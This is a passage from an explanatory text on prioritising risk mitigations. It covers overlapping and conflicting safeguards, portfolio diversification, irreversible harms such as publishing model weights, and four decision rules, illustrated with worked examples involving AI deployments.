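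Waiting for a study also leaves the company exposed to the danger for longer. If the safeguards protect the company only for the coming year, and the danger is spread evenly over that year, a perfect study that took longer than about three months would not be worth waiting for, even if it were free. Safeguards that last for many years would justify a longer study. The company could buy the backup immediately, since no study result would change that decision.

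### When one mitigation affects several risks

In the example, each mitigation affects only one risk. In practice, as Talbot notes, one mitigation often reduces several. Suppose that restricting the agent's access to data also prevents 15% of wrong refunds. This adds $150,000 to its benefit, for a total of $630,000 per $100,000 spent, and moves it from second place to first. A table that lists one mitigation beside each risk would not show this added benefit.

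Mitigations can also overlap. The company could, for example, install an alarm for unusual downloads that costs $50,000 and would prevent 60% of data thefts if used alone. It would reduce expected loss by $720,000 per $100,000 spent, the most of any mitigation. But if the company has already restricted access, only $120,000 of expected loss from theft remains. If the alarm still catches 60% of it, the reduction is $72,000, or $144,000 per $100,000, and the alarm falls to last place. The managers therefore have to recalculate the order after each purchase.

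Some mitigations make another risk worse. The backup might contain a second copy of the customer data, which thieves could also target. If this raised the probability of theft from 0.01 to 0.013, the expected loss from theft would rise by $180,000. The backup prevents only $150,000 of losses from outages, so although it is at the top of the list, it would increase the total expected loss. A ranked list could not show this, but Jansma's method could, because it estimates the risk for each combination of barriers.

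The effects of several mitigations may also be uncertain for the same reason. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that a priority list can then fail to give the best result. Suppose a company can afford two of three safeguards. The first two rely on the same detection program, which has an even chance of working, and each saves $10 million if it works. The third relies on a different program, which also has an even chance of working, and saves $9 million if it does.

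| Choice | Average saving | Chance of saving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The two highest on the list | $10 million | 50% |
| One of those and the third | $9.5 million | 25% |

A company that could not survive a complete failure would have good reason to accept the lower average. The two safeguards at the top of the list share a detection program, which is a common cause of failure for both.

Investors deal with a similar problem by holding assets that don't all lose value together. Cox recommends choosing a portfolio of safeguards in the same way, and Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, criticise methods that look at single sources of risk or add them up. Turk (2022), in *A Portfolio Approach to Policymaking Uncertainty*, applies the idea to law, where scholars have mostly looked for the single rule that copes best with uncertainty. The approach is harder to apply to AI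 safeguards because a company may have no record of how they fail together, while investors have long records of how prices move together.

### Permanent losses and harms with no common unit

An expected loss doesn't show whether the company could undo the damage. If an AI developer publishes a model's weights, for example, other people can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Waiting may therefore be worthwhile even when the expected benefits of publishing are greater than the expected harm.

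Suppose publishing a model now would bring benefits of 30, with a 10% chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and causes a loss of 200. The expected result is 30 − 20 = 10. If the developer waits a year, it will find out whether the model is dangerous, but the benefits will fall to 20. It would then publish only if the model was safe, so the expected result of waiting is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is better. But if the developer learned nothing during the year, it would lose a year of benefits without reducing the danger.

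Different kinds of harm are even harder to compare. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a single matrix can cover several kinds of loss if they can be considered in common terms, such as money, but a death and the exposure of someone's medical records are not different amounts of the same loss.

The blood infection study shows how much can depend on the conversion. Vatanpour and colleagues judged the severity of HIV to be 100,000 and that of TT virus, a mild infection, to be 10. From data, they estimated frequencies of one in a million for HIV and 0.3 for TT virus. The calculated risks are therefore 0.1 for HIV and 3 for TT virus, which makes the mild infection look 30 times as important. If they had judged HIV to be a million times as severe as TT virus instead of 10,000 times, HIV would have ranked higher.

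Economists often value safety by looking at how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. This gives a common unit, but rich people can usually pay more than poor people, so a government that used each group's own figure could spend more to protect the rich. Many governments avoid this by using one average value for everybody, which is also an ethical choice.

### Four rules for choosing

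Organisations have several rules for making these decisions, which require agreement on different things.

| Rule | What it recommends | What people have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The largest reduction in expected loss for the money | Probabilities and a common unit of harm |
| Tolerability ceiling | Bringing every risk below a limit, then reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable | The limit, and how much cost is too much |
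| Robust decision making | A plan that performs acceptably in many possible futures | Which futures to consider, and what is acceptable |
| Multi-criteria weighting | The option with the highest weighted score | The criteria, scores and weights |

The worked example uses the **expected value** rule. Cox and economists who support cost-benefit analysis defend versions of this rule, arguing that ignoring costs wastes money that could have prevented more harm elsewhere. Their argument is strong when the company can estimate the probabilities and survive the losses. A company that could not survive its largest possible loss can give such losses extra weight, but it then has to decide how much.

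A **tolerability ceiling** protects people whose safety would be expensive to improve. An employer who ranks safeguards by expected value might leave one worker in great danger because the same money could prevent more injuries elsewhere. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a ceiling on the yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. Below the ceiling, British law still requires an employer to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An employer might therefore have to spend $150,000 to prevent harm worth $100,000, which expected value would not justify.

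The nuclear weapon limits of 1968 were also ceilings. Kaplan and Garrick, who held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, would object to any fixed limit. A ceiling is hard to apply when the estimate is very uncertain. If the company set a limit of one in 1,000 for data theft, its estimates would range from a tenth of the limit to 50 times the limit. If several risks exceed their ceilings and there isn't enough money to reduce them all, the rule doesn't specify which to reduce first.

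**Robust decision making** is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a plan in many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change the plan to deal with them. They often compare plans by "regret", the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

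The company's largest possible regret from restricted access is about $195,000, if theft turns out to be very unlikely. Its largest possible regret from staff checks is $2.2 million, if the probability of theft is 0.05. A manager who wants to keep the largest regret small would choose restricted access, without having to decide how likely each case is. But if the highest plausible probability of theft were below about 0.008, the same rule would favour staff checks. Experts who can't agree on probabilities may also disagree about which futures are plausible enough to include.

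**Multi-criteria weighting** keeps different kinds of harm separate until the last step. People score each option on each criterion, weight the criteria and add up the weighted scores. Adding them assumes that the value of an improvement on one criterion doesn't depend on how the option scores on the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the classic defence of the method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

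Imagine a hospital that can afford one of three changes to a diagnostic AI system:

| Option | Preventing deaths | Protecting privacy |
|---|---|---|
| More checks by doctors | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger encryption | 0 | 100 |
| Smaller system that stores less data | 60 | 60 |

The smaller system scores 60 whatever the weights are. It has the highest score if preventing deaths gets between 40% and 60% of the total weight. A doctor who would give it 45% and a patient who would give it 55% can therefore choose the same option without settling their disagreement. If the patient would give it 70%, a different option scores highest for them, and the two will have to discuss the weights.

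The weights have to reflect how much harm is at stake. A score of 100 for preventing deaths could mean saving one life in 1,000 years, while a score of 100 for privacy means protecting the records of a million patients. The hospital should ask people to compare those two outcomes when they choose the weights. Without the numbers, most people would say that preventing deaths matters more than protecting privacy and might give it 90% of the weight, which could lead to a decision they would reject.
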